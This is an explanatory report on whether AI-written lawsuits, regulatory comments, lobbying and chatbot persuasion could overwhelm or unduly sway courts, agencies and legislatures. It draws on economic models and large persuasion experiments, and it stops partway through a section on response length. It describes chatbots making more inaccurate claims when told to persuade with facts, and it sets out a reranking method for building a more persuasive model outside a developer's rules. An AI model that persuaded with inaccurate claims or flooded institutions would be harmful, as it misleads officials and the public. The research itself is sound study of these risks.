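# AI Litigation, Lobbying and Persuasion: Could They Overwhelm Courts, Agencies and Legislatures?

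## What courts, agencies and legislatures must do with what they receive

Courts, regulatory agencies and legislatures all receive text from outside, including lawsuits, motions, comments on proposed regulations, letters and briefing papers, and officials base their decisions partly on it. Until recently, someone, often an expensive professional, had to spend hours writing such text, which limited how much these institutions received. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have removed most of that time and expense. Whether people or firms with capable AI could swamp these institutions or sway their decisions depends first on what each institution must do with the documents it receives, which in the United States differs a good deal among the three.

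### Courts

A federal court may not decline a case because it already has too many. In *Sprint Communications v. Jacobs* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a federal court with jurisdiction has a "virtually unflagging" obligation to hear and decide cases. Sprint, a telephone company, had taken the same dispute over access fees to a federal court and an Iowa state court, partly as a precaution, and the federal judge had stood aside for the state case. The Justices unanimously held that the judge should have gone ahead. A federal court must stand aside for a pending state criminal prosecution and a few other kinds of state proceeding, but an ordinary parallel lawsuit does not justify doing so.

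A court clerk has even less discretion. Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the clerk may not refuse a document solely because its form is wrong.

Courts are even more patient with people who have no lawyer, called pro se litigants. William Erickson, a Colorado prisoner, sued without counsel after prison officials stopped his hepatitis C treatment. The lower courts threw the complaint out, and the appeals court called its allegations of harm too conclusory. In *Erickson v. Pardus* (2007) the U.S. Supreme Court revived the case, ruling that judges must read a pro se document liberally and hold it to less stringent standards than a lawyer's pleading. The Court has never said exactly what liberal reading requires, and appeals courts differ in how generously they read. The rule makes more work for judges, who have to look for a valid claim that the writer may have failed to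 state. Judges developed it for people who wrote clumsily and could not afford a lawyer, and it still applies when those people use a language model to produce fluent prose at any length.

A court does not have to hold a trial on every complaint it receives. A judge can dismiss a complaint that states no legal claim, fine a party who files in bad faith, and issue a pre-filing order requiring a persistent abuser to get permission before filing anything new. But someone still has to read the papers before deciding that they have no merit.

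### Agencies

Federal agencies fill in the detail of laws that Congress writes broadly. They usually do this through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment on it, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). The agency must also respond to significant comments, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Levin (2025) notes in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that the governing statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, does not explicitly require a response. Judges developed that requirement over decades, partly to check that agencies had actually considered the comments.

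Under a common formula, a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies may pass over comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. Levin discusses two tax cases that show how little this helps agencies predict which comments need an answer. The Treasury had issued a regulation on tax deductions for conservation land, and a New York land conservancy had warned that one provision might deter donors. One federal appeals court held that the Treasury's response was too cursory. The next year, another court held that the same comment had not needed a response.

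An agency that misjudges which comments need a full answer can lose its rule, at least for a time. *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2024, concerned a single ozone plan for 23 states. The agency had chosen the plan's pollution controls for their cost-effectiveness across the whole group. Commenters asked what would happen if some states dropped out, and the agency replied only that the plan would still apply to the rest. A series of court orders then removed twelve states, which accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions that the plan was meant to address. The Court put the plan on hold by five votes to four. Levin recounts that Justice Barrett, dissenting, found the objection in only one comment in a voluminous file, and considered even that one ambiguous. If she read the file correctly, one passage in one comment was enough to stop a multi-state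 rule, so agency lawyers cannot safely leave any comment unread.

The number of comments matters much less. *Robotic rulemaking*, an early Brookings essay on chatbots and regulation, explains that the law generally neither requires nor allows agencies to tally public opinion. Agencies want facts and technical arguments from comments. A flood of comments therefore hurts an agency mainly by creating work. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) gives the example of the national limit on fine particles in the air, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo attributes this to the whole accumulation of procedure, of which comments are only one part.

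### Legislatures

Legislators have no legal duty to answer the public. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the rights to speak, associate and petition do not require policymakers to listen or respond. Members of Congress have their mail read anyway, because they want re-election and need to know what is going wrong in their districts.

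Congress receives upwards of 50 million emails a year, according to estimates cited in *From electric typewriters to AI, constituent engagement has changed* (Fitch, 2025). Some House offices get more than 180,000 a year, or about 700 every working day. According to the forum post *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, the average House office received about 12,500 communications a year in the 1970s and 65,000 emails in 2020. These figures are rough and hard to reconcile with the same post's total of over 200 million communications to Congress in 2004.

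In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, the political scientist Michael Neblo (2025) told a House subcommittee that only one in seven eligible citizens had contacted their representative in the previous year. Because so few do, a modest number of extra letters, real or invented, could shift what a district appears to think. Ken Ward (2025), who runs the House's own digital service, said in testimony under the same title that advocates were already using generative AI to "engage and target" Congress.

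*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbying as a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to carefully chosen legislators. It rejects the view that lobbying works by buying votes or changing minds. On this view, the lobbyist does part of the legislator's work. Skilled labour is then the scarce resource in the exchange, and AI makes skilled labour with text cheap.

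### Effort as an unplanned filter

These general duties don't limit how much one person may send, and for a long time there was little need for a limit. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and co-author Nathan Sanders write that many institutions relied on the difficulty of writing to limit volume. Their first example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many came from machines, and later reopened. A court cannot stop accepting filings in this way, and an agency needs good cause to skip the comment period.

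Staff could also take a long, original letter as a sign that the writer cared and perhaps knew something. A congressional aide whom Fitch interviewed recalled that people who wrote by hand had to sit down and think first. Organised groups avoided this effort through mass comment campaigns, which deliver many identical or similar comments under different names, but the comments were so alike that they were easy to spot and handle. Richard Revesz, who until January 2025 headed the White House office that reviews regulations, reported that software had reduced one agency's 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones.

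A language model can word each of the 300,000 comments differently. The Brookings essay predicted that this would strain the grouping software and slow rulemaking further. It also raised the possibility of what game theorists call a pooling equilibrium, in which officials can no longer tell honest comments from malicious ones and so discount them all. The law does not let an agency dismiss every comment this way, but a tired official can read them inattentively and still formally comply.

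The effort of writing was never a fair filter, because it stopped people who were short of time, education or English but barely slowed a company with a law firm on retainer. Schneier and Sanders therefore count the spread of writing help as a gain. They think the harm comes from fraud, especially by lobbyists who pass off machine-written letters as the views of many separate citizens. That seems right about influence but less convincing about volume, since honest letters take as long to read as fraudulent ones.

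### Overload and undue influence

An AI system's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. An obedient AI reliably does what its principal asks, whether or not the result is good for others. For now, the principal usually stays directly involved. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* summarises a study of 84 cases in which AI-aided requests strained government services across eleven jurisdictions. In nearly nine out of ten cases, a model drafted the requests and a person sent them.

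Overload occurs when an institution receives more than it can properly consider, so that delays grow or scrutiny falls. Sydney's city council had a small case of it in 2026. Its record for submissions on one development application had been 800. Then a go-kart track's lease came under threat, its operators appealed on social media, and supporters sent 3,682 submissions with AI help, nearly all on the same side. An operator estimated that the submissions totaled 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. The 45-day estimate comes from an interested party and looks high, since reading 345,000 words at an ordinary speed takes about three working days. The rest of the time would have to go to logging and weighing thousands of separate documents. The submissions averaged fewer than a hundred words each, and RadicalxChange reports no fraud, so overload can occur without long documents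 or false names.

Added work can also come from inside the institution. Requests to the office that drafts bills for the House rose 72 percent in the first sixty days of the current Congress, and its attorneys report that cleaning up AI-drafted text from members' staff takes longer than drafting from scratch would.

Undue influence is the failure in which an institution still functions, but its decisions follow the party with the best tools for persuasion instead of the merits or the public's views. Suppose an agency is considering a limit on an industrial solvent. The manufacturer's AI reviews every relevant study and writes a well-sourced objection to each paragraph of the proposal, while people who live near the plant send a few letters about headaches. Staff answer everything on time, but the agency sets the final limit twice as high as the evidence warrants. To outsiders, this would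 look much like honest deliberation.

Undue influence is hard to measure, with or without AI. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that well-funded groups can gain an advantage by bombarding an agency with technical material, which Wagner called information capture. In the research that Tran and colleagues review, early studies found little sign that business commenters had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that they did. Even then, a rule that matches an industry's wishes does not prove capture, because the industry may have had the better argument. Tran and colleagues' own count of 2,664 comments on AI policy gives the capture theory little support, because comments from businesses introduced less evidence than comments of equal length from other groups.

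### How the worry developed

Machine-written comments are older than chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission consulted on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and received over 20 million comments. Observers believed software had drafted at least a million. Many were filed under the names of people who had not written or approved them. In 2019 a Harvard undergraduate submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposal about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to test whether it could be done.

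Schneier and Sanders recalled both episodes in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, in a *New York Times* essay that also appeared on Schneier on Security as *AI and Political Lobbying*. They worried less about the flood of letters than about targeting. A system that could map political networks might identify the legislator with the most leverage over a tax bill, find the interest group that legislator listens to, and write the right message for each of them. Human lobbyists already do this, but their expertise is expensive and takes decades to acquire, and most firms work within a single state, while software could work in every state at once.

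The essay was a forecast. It predicted that the already powerful would gain most, because lobbying would still require money for campaign contributions and insiders with access to officials. An addendum pointed to a working prototype of one part of what the essay forecast, a language model that used a company's annual filing to judge whether a bill affected the company and, if so, drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

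In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to strange outcomes. He offered no evidence. His prediction was about how messages affect the people who receive them, whereas the early warnings about comments were about their quantity.

A later argument connects both concerns to AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If that research succeeds so well that every system obeys its principal, no system will refuse its principal's harmful instructions. Judges, regulators and legislators will then have to restrain the principal, who can use AI to overwhelm these same people with documents or persuade them.

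The evidence on whether that could happen begins with formal models, which work out what follows if writing becomes easier but reading does not. They are only as good as their assumptions. Experiments on the public, and then on lawmakers and officials, come next. They measure persuasion directly, but usually under artificial conditions. Court records, followed by comment and complaint records, show how much arrived but seldom who or what wrote it. Documented campaigns follow, which prove that a tactic is possible but not how common it is. The countermeasures that institutions have tried come after that. Forecasts about far more capable systems are last because there is the least to check them against.

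## Models of overload and influence

Economists and operations researchers were modelling crowded institutions and paid persuasion decades before chatbots. Their models include quantities that cheap writing changes, such as the rate at which cases arrive or the cost of making an argument. The numbers below are illustrative unless attributed to a named author, and readers can change any of them to check whether an alarming result still holds.

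### Queues near capacity

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has one server who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and no case is withdrawn. (The gaps between arrivals and the handling times both follow exponential distributions.) As long as capacity exceeds the arrival rate, the average time a case spends in the system, including the wait, is 1/(capacity − arrival rate).

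If a court can finish 100 cases a month and 50 arrive each month, the average case takes a little over half a day. At 90 arrivals it takes three days, and at 99 it takes a month. Going from 50 cases to 90 multiplies the delay by five, and the next nine cases multiply it by ten. Above 100 there is no stable average because the backlog keeps growing. With 110 arrivals, it grows by ten cases a month.

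The delay climbs so steeply because a judge cannot save idle hours from a quiet day for a busy one, and a court near capacity has few quiet hours in which to catch up. The harm from extra AI-written filings therefore depends on how much spare capacity a court had before they arrived. The nine extra cases that lengthen the delay from three days to a month at a court near capacity would add about three hours at the court with 50 cases.

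Real courts have many judges, and most cases last for months because the parties need time, so only the shape of the curve applies to them. The formula gives a long-run average, and the queue in a court this close to capacity takes years to reach it.

A more serious objection is that judges triage, spending less time on a hopeless complaint than on a patent dispute. Suppose that 90 of the monthly cases are ordinary and that a judge can dispose of a hopeless one in a tenth of the usual time. The court then has room for 100 hopeless filings a month instead of ten. People who can produce a complaint in an evening instead of a fortnight might still fill that room. The judge could also take ordinary cases first. If sorting took no time, ordinary cases would still take three days on average, however many hopeless ones were waiting.

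Both remedies require the judge to recognise a hopeless case quickly. Clumsy writing used to make such cases easier to spot, but a hopeless complaint that is fluent and full of citations takes longer to identify. Any sorting rule will also put some valid claims in the slow queue, where they may wait indefinitely.

The judge can also cope by spending less time on each case, which outsiders would hardly notice. If the judge spends 10 percent less time on every case, capacity rises from 100 to about 111, and with 99 arrivals the average case takes two and a half days, which is faster than before the surge. Stable waiting times are therefore poor evidence that a court is not overloaded, because the judge may be keeping up by examining cases less carefully. AI that helped court staff read faster would also raise capacity, and whether scrutiny suffered would depend on how well it read.

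### Suits worth filing only for the settlement

The queueing model assumes that filings arrive, without explaining why people file them. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) examines why anyone would file a claim that both sides know to be weak.

In the model, a plaintiff pays $25 to file a claim. Taking it through trial would cost another $100, for a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000. That chance is worth $10, so the plaintiff will drop the case if the defendant fights. The defendant knows this but will still settle for any amount below $200, because fighting the claim costs $200 and ignoring it means losing $1,000 by default.

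In general, a plaintiff who would never go to trial still gains by filing whenever filing costs less than both the defendant's cost of defence and the sum at stake. The chance of winning matters only if the plaintiff would go to trial, which happens when the expected judgment at least covers the plaintiff's own trial costs. The plaintiff can then demand the cost of defence plus the expected judgment, up to the full sum claimed.

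In an example with present-day prices, a lawyer charges $5,000 to draft a complaint and a federal court charges $405 to open a civil case. The plaintiff has a hopeless $50,000 claim that the defendant would have to spend $4,000 to defeat. Suing isn't worthwhile, because it costs $5,405 and the defendant would pay at most $4,000 to settle. If AI brings the cost of drafting close to zero, the plaintiff pays $405 and can clear as much as $3,595. The suits that become profitable are those that cost a defendant between $405 and $5,405 to defeat, since anything more expensive was already worth filing. These cases are small, but there could be many of them. A $50,000 budget that once paid for nine complaints would now pay for 123.

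AI may also lower the plaintiff's cost of continuing a case, which makes the threat of a trial more credible. If the same claim has a 10 percent chance of success, the expected judgment is $5,000. If a trial would cost the plaintiff $15,000, the defendant can ignore the threat and will pay $4,000 at most. If AI reduces the plaintiff's trial costs to $1,000, the threat is credible and the defendant should pay up to $9,000. Rasmusen (1998) made a similar point about companies whose lawyers draw a flat salary. A company that has already paid its lawyers and has no other work for them can credibly threaten to use them. A monthly AI subscription has much the same effect, although the plaintiff still has to make time to appear in court.

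Defendants can use AI too. If it cuts the $4,000 defence to $300, the defence costs less than the filing fee and the suit is pointless. If it cuts the defence only to $1,000, the plaintiff can still clear $595. The result depends on how much of the defence cost goes to writing, and Rosenberg and Shavell thought that much of it went to gathering evidence. They noted that the defendant's one fairly cheap option was a motion to dismiss, which a sufficiently skilled plaintiff could word the complaint to survive. AI does not seem to have given people without lawyers that skill so far, since *The New Pro Se* (2026) associates signs of AI drafting with more dismissals and no higher rate of winning.

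Defendants who face many similar suits are better able to fight them. Rosenberg and Shavell imagined 1,000 such suits, with $20,000 of shared preparation and $50 of work on each, for an average cost of $70 a suit. At that cost, a bank should fight every suit, and the reputation it earns may deter future ones. A small landlord who is sued once has neither advantage. If AI does encourage nuisance suits, they will probably target people like the landlord, or vary enough in their facts that a large defendant cannot reuse its preparation.

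Under a loser-pays rule, the model predicts no nuisance suits, because the defendant recovers the $200. Rosenberg and Shavell did not consider this enough reason to recommend the rule. It encourages strong claims as well as discouraging weak ones, so the total number of suits might rise. It also works only if the loser has the money to pay.

The model also gives leverage to plaintiffs with good claims. A plaintiff with a 70 percent chance of winning $300, whose trial would cost $250, can settle for up to $200 by the same reasoning. A measure that stops the nuisance suit may also stop this one. Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants make any settlement unenforceable, so that nobody would sue just to get one. In *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, Sichelman objected on behalf of plaintiffs with good cases.

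All of this assumes that both sides know how weak the claim is. Lucian Bebchuk and other economists have since modelled defendants who don't know this and may pay because the claim might be a good one. AI-written complaints that all look competent would make weak claims even harder to recognize.

In the basic model, every profitable claim settles without a judge having to decide anything, so a wave of nuisance suits could cost defendants a great deal while adding little to judges' work. That work would start when defendants refused to pay. A large company that refuses to settle in order to deter future plaintiffs therefore adds to the court backlog.

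### Contests of effort

Lawsuits and lobbying campaigns often have two sides that respond to each other. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled such conflicts as contests in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the results.

Measure effort in pages of persuasive material. Side 1 produces G1 pages at a cost of c1 each, side 2 produces G2 pages at c2 each, and winning is worth V to either side. Each keeps writing until one more page would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize. For side 1 that point comes when V × G2/(G1 + G2)² equals c1, and for side 2 when V × G1/(G1 + G2)² equals c2. Dividing one equation by the other shows that the ratio of pages, G1/G2, equals c2/c1, so side 1 wins with probability c2/(c1 + c2). Adding the equations shows that the two sides together write V/(c1 + c2) pages. With a prize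 of $1 million, the results are:

| Cost per page | Side 1's pages | Side 2's pages | Total pages | Side 1's chance | Spending by each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for both | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50% | $250,000 |
| $10 for side 1, $100 for side 2 | 8,260 | 830 | 9,090 | 91% | $82,600 |
| $10 for both | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 50% | $250,000 |

In this model, AI produces undue influence when only one side has access to it. That side wins 91 percent of the time, while the total number of pages less than doubles. Side 2, which lacks the cheap technology, cuts its own pages by two-thirds because most of them are no longer worth paying for, and an official might think it had lost interest in the dispute. When both sides have the technology, the result is overload. The odds return to even and neither side saves any money, but the official has ten times as much to read.

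Equal access to AI restores even odds only if both sides have the same amount at stake. A solvent manufacturer may have ten times as much at stake as the neighbours who organise against it. Even if both sides use the same AI at the same price, the manufacturer then wins 91 percent of the time, because its larger stake makes it worthwhile to write ten times as much as they do.

The basic contest model also leaves out the merits of each side's case. Corchón covers a version in which each side starts with a prior chance of winning, which can represent the strength of its case. If costs and stakes are equal, both sides make the same effort and the final odds match the prior ones, so a side with a 25 percent case wins 25 percent of the time. But if that side can write at a tenth of its opponent's cost, its chance rises to 77 percent with no change in the merits, which is close to a definition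 of undue influence.

The contest model is weakest in its treatment of attention. Officials do not become steadily more convinced with every page. Economists allow for this by raising each side's effort to a power before calculating the shares. A power of one gives the results above, and a power of zero means that effort makes no difference. At one half, a side with a tenfold cost advantage wins 76 percent of the time instead of 91, and at one quarter it wins 64 percent. The effect on volume is the same at any power between zero and one: a tenfold fall in both sides' costs still multiplies the pages by ten. A judge who pays little attention to length therefore receives fewer pages to begin with but the same proportional increase. A hard page limit would stop the increase and move the spending to whatever the limit does not cover.

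Agencies often point out that they weigh the substance of submissions, not their number. In the model, this objection applies to the cost figures, because effort has to mean whatever moves the decision. If that is a laboratory study or a credible witness, AI lowers only part of the cost. Suppose that $20 of each $100 of persuasive effort goes on writing, and one side's AI cuts the $20 to $2. That side's total cost falls to $82, and its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to only 55 percent. Much of the disagreement about AI and influence could be about the share of the cost that AI can reduce. That share is probably small in a dispute over toxicology and large in one over the wording of a contract. Even where it is small, it could grow, since AI systems increasingly do analysis as well as writing.

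*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) derives the formula, in which the chance of winning depends on shares of effort, from a model of a court. The court starts with some belief about guilt, sees evidence from both sides, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The verdict then depends on the truth, the court's biases and the money each side spent. The modeled court takes evidence at face value, without considering who produced a document or what they left out. An experienced judge considers both, and might reasonably discount a polished brief once polish takes no effort. That would reduce the advantage of the side with better AI, but it would also hurt an honest party whose brief looks the same.

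In their model, the chance of winning rises smoothly with effort because the two sides are unsure what the court believed at the start. If both sides know those beliefs exactly, the side that puts in more resources always wins. An AI that could predict a particular judge well would move real disputes closer to that outcome, so small advantages in resources would matter more.

Other plausible formulas produce different behaviour. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016) studied contests in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. In one version, neither side reacts to the other's effort, so the side without AI would file as many pages as before, instead of cutting them by two-thirds, and would lose more often. Lawsuits and regulations also involve several issues at once. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric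 Players*, analysed such contests between players with unequal costs. When effort has a weak enough effect on who wins each issue, both players spread their effort evenly over all of them. With three issues, this requires the power described above to be no higher than one half. A party with cheap AI would then have no reason to concentrate on one decisive point, and officials would face more material on every issue.

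### Reading costs and information capture

In the contest model, the official who picks the winner spends no time or effort on the decision. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) focuses on the time officials spend reading. Most writers keep their work short because otherwise nobody would read it, and appeals courts enforce brevity by limiting pages, margins and even type size. People who comment on a US regulation face no such limit, and the agency has to do the reading. Wagner calls this lack of pressure to be brief "filter failure". It makes "information capture" possible, in which a party submits so much technical material that it wears down the agency and the other parties without having to persuade anyone. The party may do this unintentionally.

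Court decisions make the problem worse by giving both commenters and agencies good reason to add material and almost none to cut it. A group that may want to sue later has to raise its objections in detail during the comment period. Judges send rules back when the agency has explained too little, but Wagner found no case of a court rejecting a rule because its explanation was too long, even though the statute asks for a "concise general statement".

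Wagner's main example is a rule on toxic air pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency issued in 1994. The proposal was more than 187 pages long and the final version was 223. Between the two, the agency dealt with more than a hundred contested issues. Formal comments on the storage tank provisions came from 22 companies and trade associations, compared with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. Eighteen days after publishing the rule, the agency reopened comment on a key issue and received another sixty formal communications. It issued its last revision at the end of 1996. The agency never explained why it set lenient limits on storage tanks.

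Wagner suggests that the smaller groups could not keep up and that an agency short of time conceded points on which the industry might have known more. Wagner presents this as conjecture, and the industry may also have been right about the tanks. But the figures show how lopsided a record can become even when humans write all of it.

In a hypothetical example, an agency has 2,000 staff hours for comments on a rule, and a proper answer to one technical objection takes 20 hours, so it can answer 100. An environmental group has 200 hours and can check ten of those. An industry association then uses AI to raise 500 well-sourced objections. The agency now has four hours for each, and the group can check one in fifty instead of one in ten. Agency officials have a strong reason to concede the objections that look most likely to end in a lawsuit. As in a nuisance suit, objections take far less work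 to raise than to answer, and the agency would settle by softening the rule.

Agencies have some protection because they only have to respond to significant comments. Caputo reports that they already triage and favour sophisticated commenters who write as if they might sue. That saves time, but it rewards the parties Wagner worried about. Caputo also suggests that agencies use AI to group comments by the issue they raise and answer each group once. This would work well for a thousand rewordings of one complaint, but 500 different objections would still need 500 answers. If AI also cut the time for a proper answer from 20 hours to four, for the agency and the environmental group alike, their workloads would return to where they started. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up checking technical claims as much as making them.

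### Lobbying as free labour

In Congress, the same easily produced text can help legislators with their work. Hall and Deardorff model lobbying as a subsidy. They assume that legislators must work to influence policy, have limited time and staff, and care about several issues, some more than others. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues and have time to spare for them.

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them because those legislators put more of the staff time they save into the lobbyist's cause. For example, an office might have 100 staff hours a week and spend 20 on farm policy and 80 on everything else. If a farm lobbyist writes a speech that would have taken the staff ten hours, the office has the equivalent of 110 hours. If it keeps its priorities, it will spend 22 hours on farm policy and 88 on the rest, so eight of the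 lobbyist's ten hours go to other causes. In an office that already spends 60 percent of its time on farm policy, only four would.

A good lobbyist limits how many of their own hours staff shift to other issues by offering help that the office can use only if it also does some of the work. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. If an office has 100 staff hours and spends 20 of them on farm policy, the lobbyist adds another 20, so farm policy gets 40 and other work keeps its 80. If the matching help leads the office to put in 30 hours instead, farm policy gets 60 and everything else, including problems that no lobbyist cares about, falls from 80 to 70, even though the legislator's views have not changed.

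AI would let a lobbyist supply ten or a hundred hours of work for each hour a legislator's staff puts in. The bottleneck then becomes the legislator's own limited time, because only a member of Congress can vote, trade favours with colleagues or use political capital. Hall and Deardorff also observe that legislators mostly lack the capacity to use information, not the information itself. A thousand pages of AI analysis would not help an office that cannot absorb them, but a finished amendment with a one-page explanation might.

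Trust is another limit. An office accepts a lobbyist's draft because it knows whom the lobbyist works for, and lying can end a lobbyist's career on Capitol Hill. Someone who sends AI-written drafts under invented names has no reputation to rely on. Public interest groups do have one, and in the model they get access without campaign money because their research is useful. Cheap analysis might therefore help a small charity more than a trade association that already employs forty analysts. Congressional offices could also use AI directly and need lobbyists less. The model cannot determine which of these effects would be largest.

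Hall and Miler extended the subsidy argument to legislators who contest agency decisions. Such interventions take a lot of work and bring legislators little reward, but lobbyists reduce that work by doing part of it themselves. An industry that is overwhelming an agency with objections can thus also help a friendly legislator ask why the rule is taking so long.

### What only data can settle

Most of these results depend on four numbers: how close an institution already was to capacity, what share of the cost of a defence or a persuasive case goes on writing, how strongly extra material influences the decision-maker, and how much AI speeds up reading compared with writing. None can be derived from theory, and each will differ between, for example, a small-claims court and an environmental agency. They will also change as AI improves, so an estimate from 2024 may be a poor guide to 2027.

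Even with good records, researchers may not be able to tell which model is at work. Longer filings from both sides could reflect a contest with equal access to AI or a run of more complicated disputes. A drop in comments from environmental groups could mean that they had given up or that they liked the proposal. Most private settlements never become public, so a boom in nuisance payments might appear in the records only as a string of cases that plaintiffs dropped soon after filing. An agency that softens a rule after 500 objections may have given in to pressure or learned something from them. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how good the objections were, which a count of filings or comments does not measure.

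## Experiments on persuading the public

Being able to produce more text helps win a contest only to the extent that the extra text persuades its readers. Researchers have measured this kind of persuasion in tens of thousands of members of the public, usually in the same way. A participant rates a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanges text messages with a persuader for about ten minutes, and rates the statement again. A control group chats about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points. An effect of ten points means that the average participant moved from, say, 40 to 50 on the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

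### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), is probably the largest of these studies. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The newest models were from spring 2025. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

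A 200-word message written by the model GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 41 percent more. Comments on regulations, briefs and letters to Congress are also one-way messages, so the figures for conversation probably overstate how much a document of similar quality would persuade.

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves.

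The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that openly available models achieved without it, and made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which already had extensive post-training, gained only about 0.6 points. A developer that forbids political persuasion on its own chatbot therefore cannot stop a determined group from building a reasonably persuasive one elsewhere.

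Personalisation mattered much less than the publicity about "microtargeting" suggests. Giving the model a participant's opinions, or training it on their age, politics and other details, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. This result concerns how to word a message to someone who has already been chosen. Schneier and Sanders worried more about software that would work out which legislator to approach, which the experiment did not test.

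The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

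Many of those extra claims were wrong. A model with web search, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 percent to 62 percent. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

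These results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model told to produce many facts may run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Whatever the cause, if the most persuasive text sent to a court or agency also contains the most errors, someone has to find them.

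### AI against expert humans

The evidence above does not show that a chatbot persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or a machine. The AI side included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which were instructed to use facts that had worked best before.

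The first human persuaders were 132 ordinary survey workers. The researchers then held a four-round tournament among 1,154 others and invited roughly the top tenth back. They paid £140 an hour for 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

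| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, eight hours of paid research, some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had also voted on which ten policy positions they could defend best, and everyone argued for those positions. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation that increased with their success relative to the AI, so they had good reason to try hard. The canvassers may have been at more of a disadvantage, since most of them presumably did not learn to canvass by typing to strangers.

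The researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, in case a few were much more persuasive than average. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average effect. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger than theirs in the same experiment.

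### Why the tie matters

In the first experiment, a debater's typical reply had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's had 294 words and took less than a second. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Under those limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

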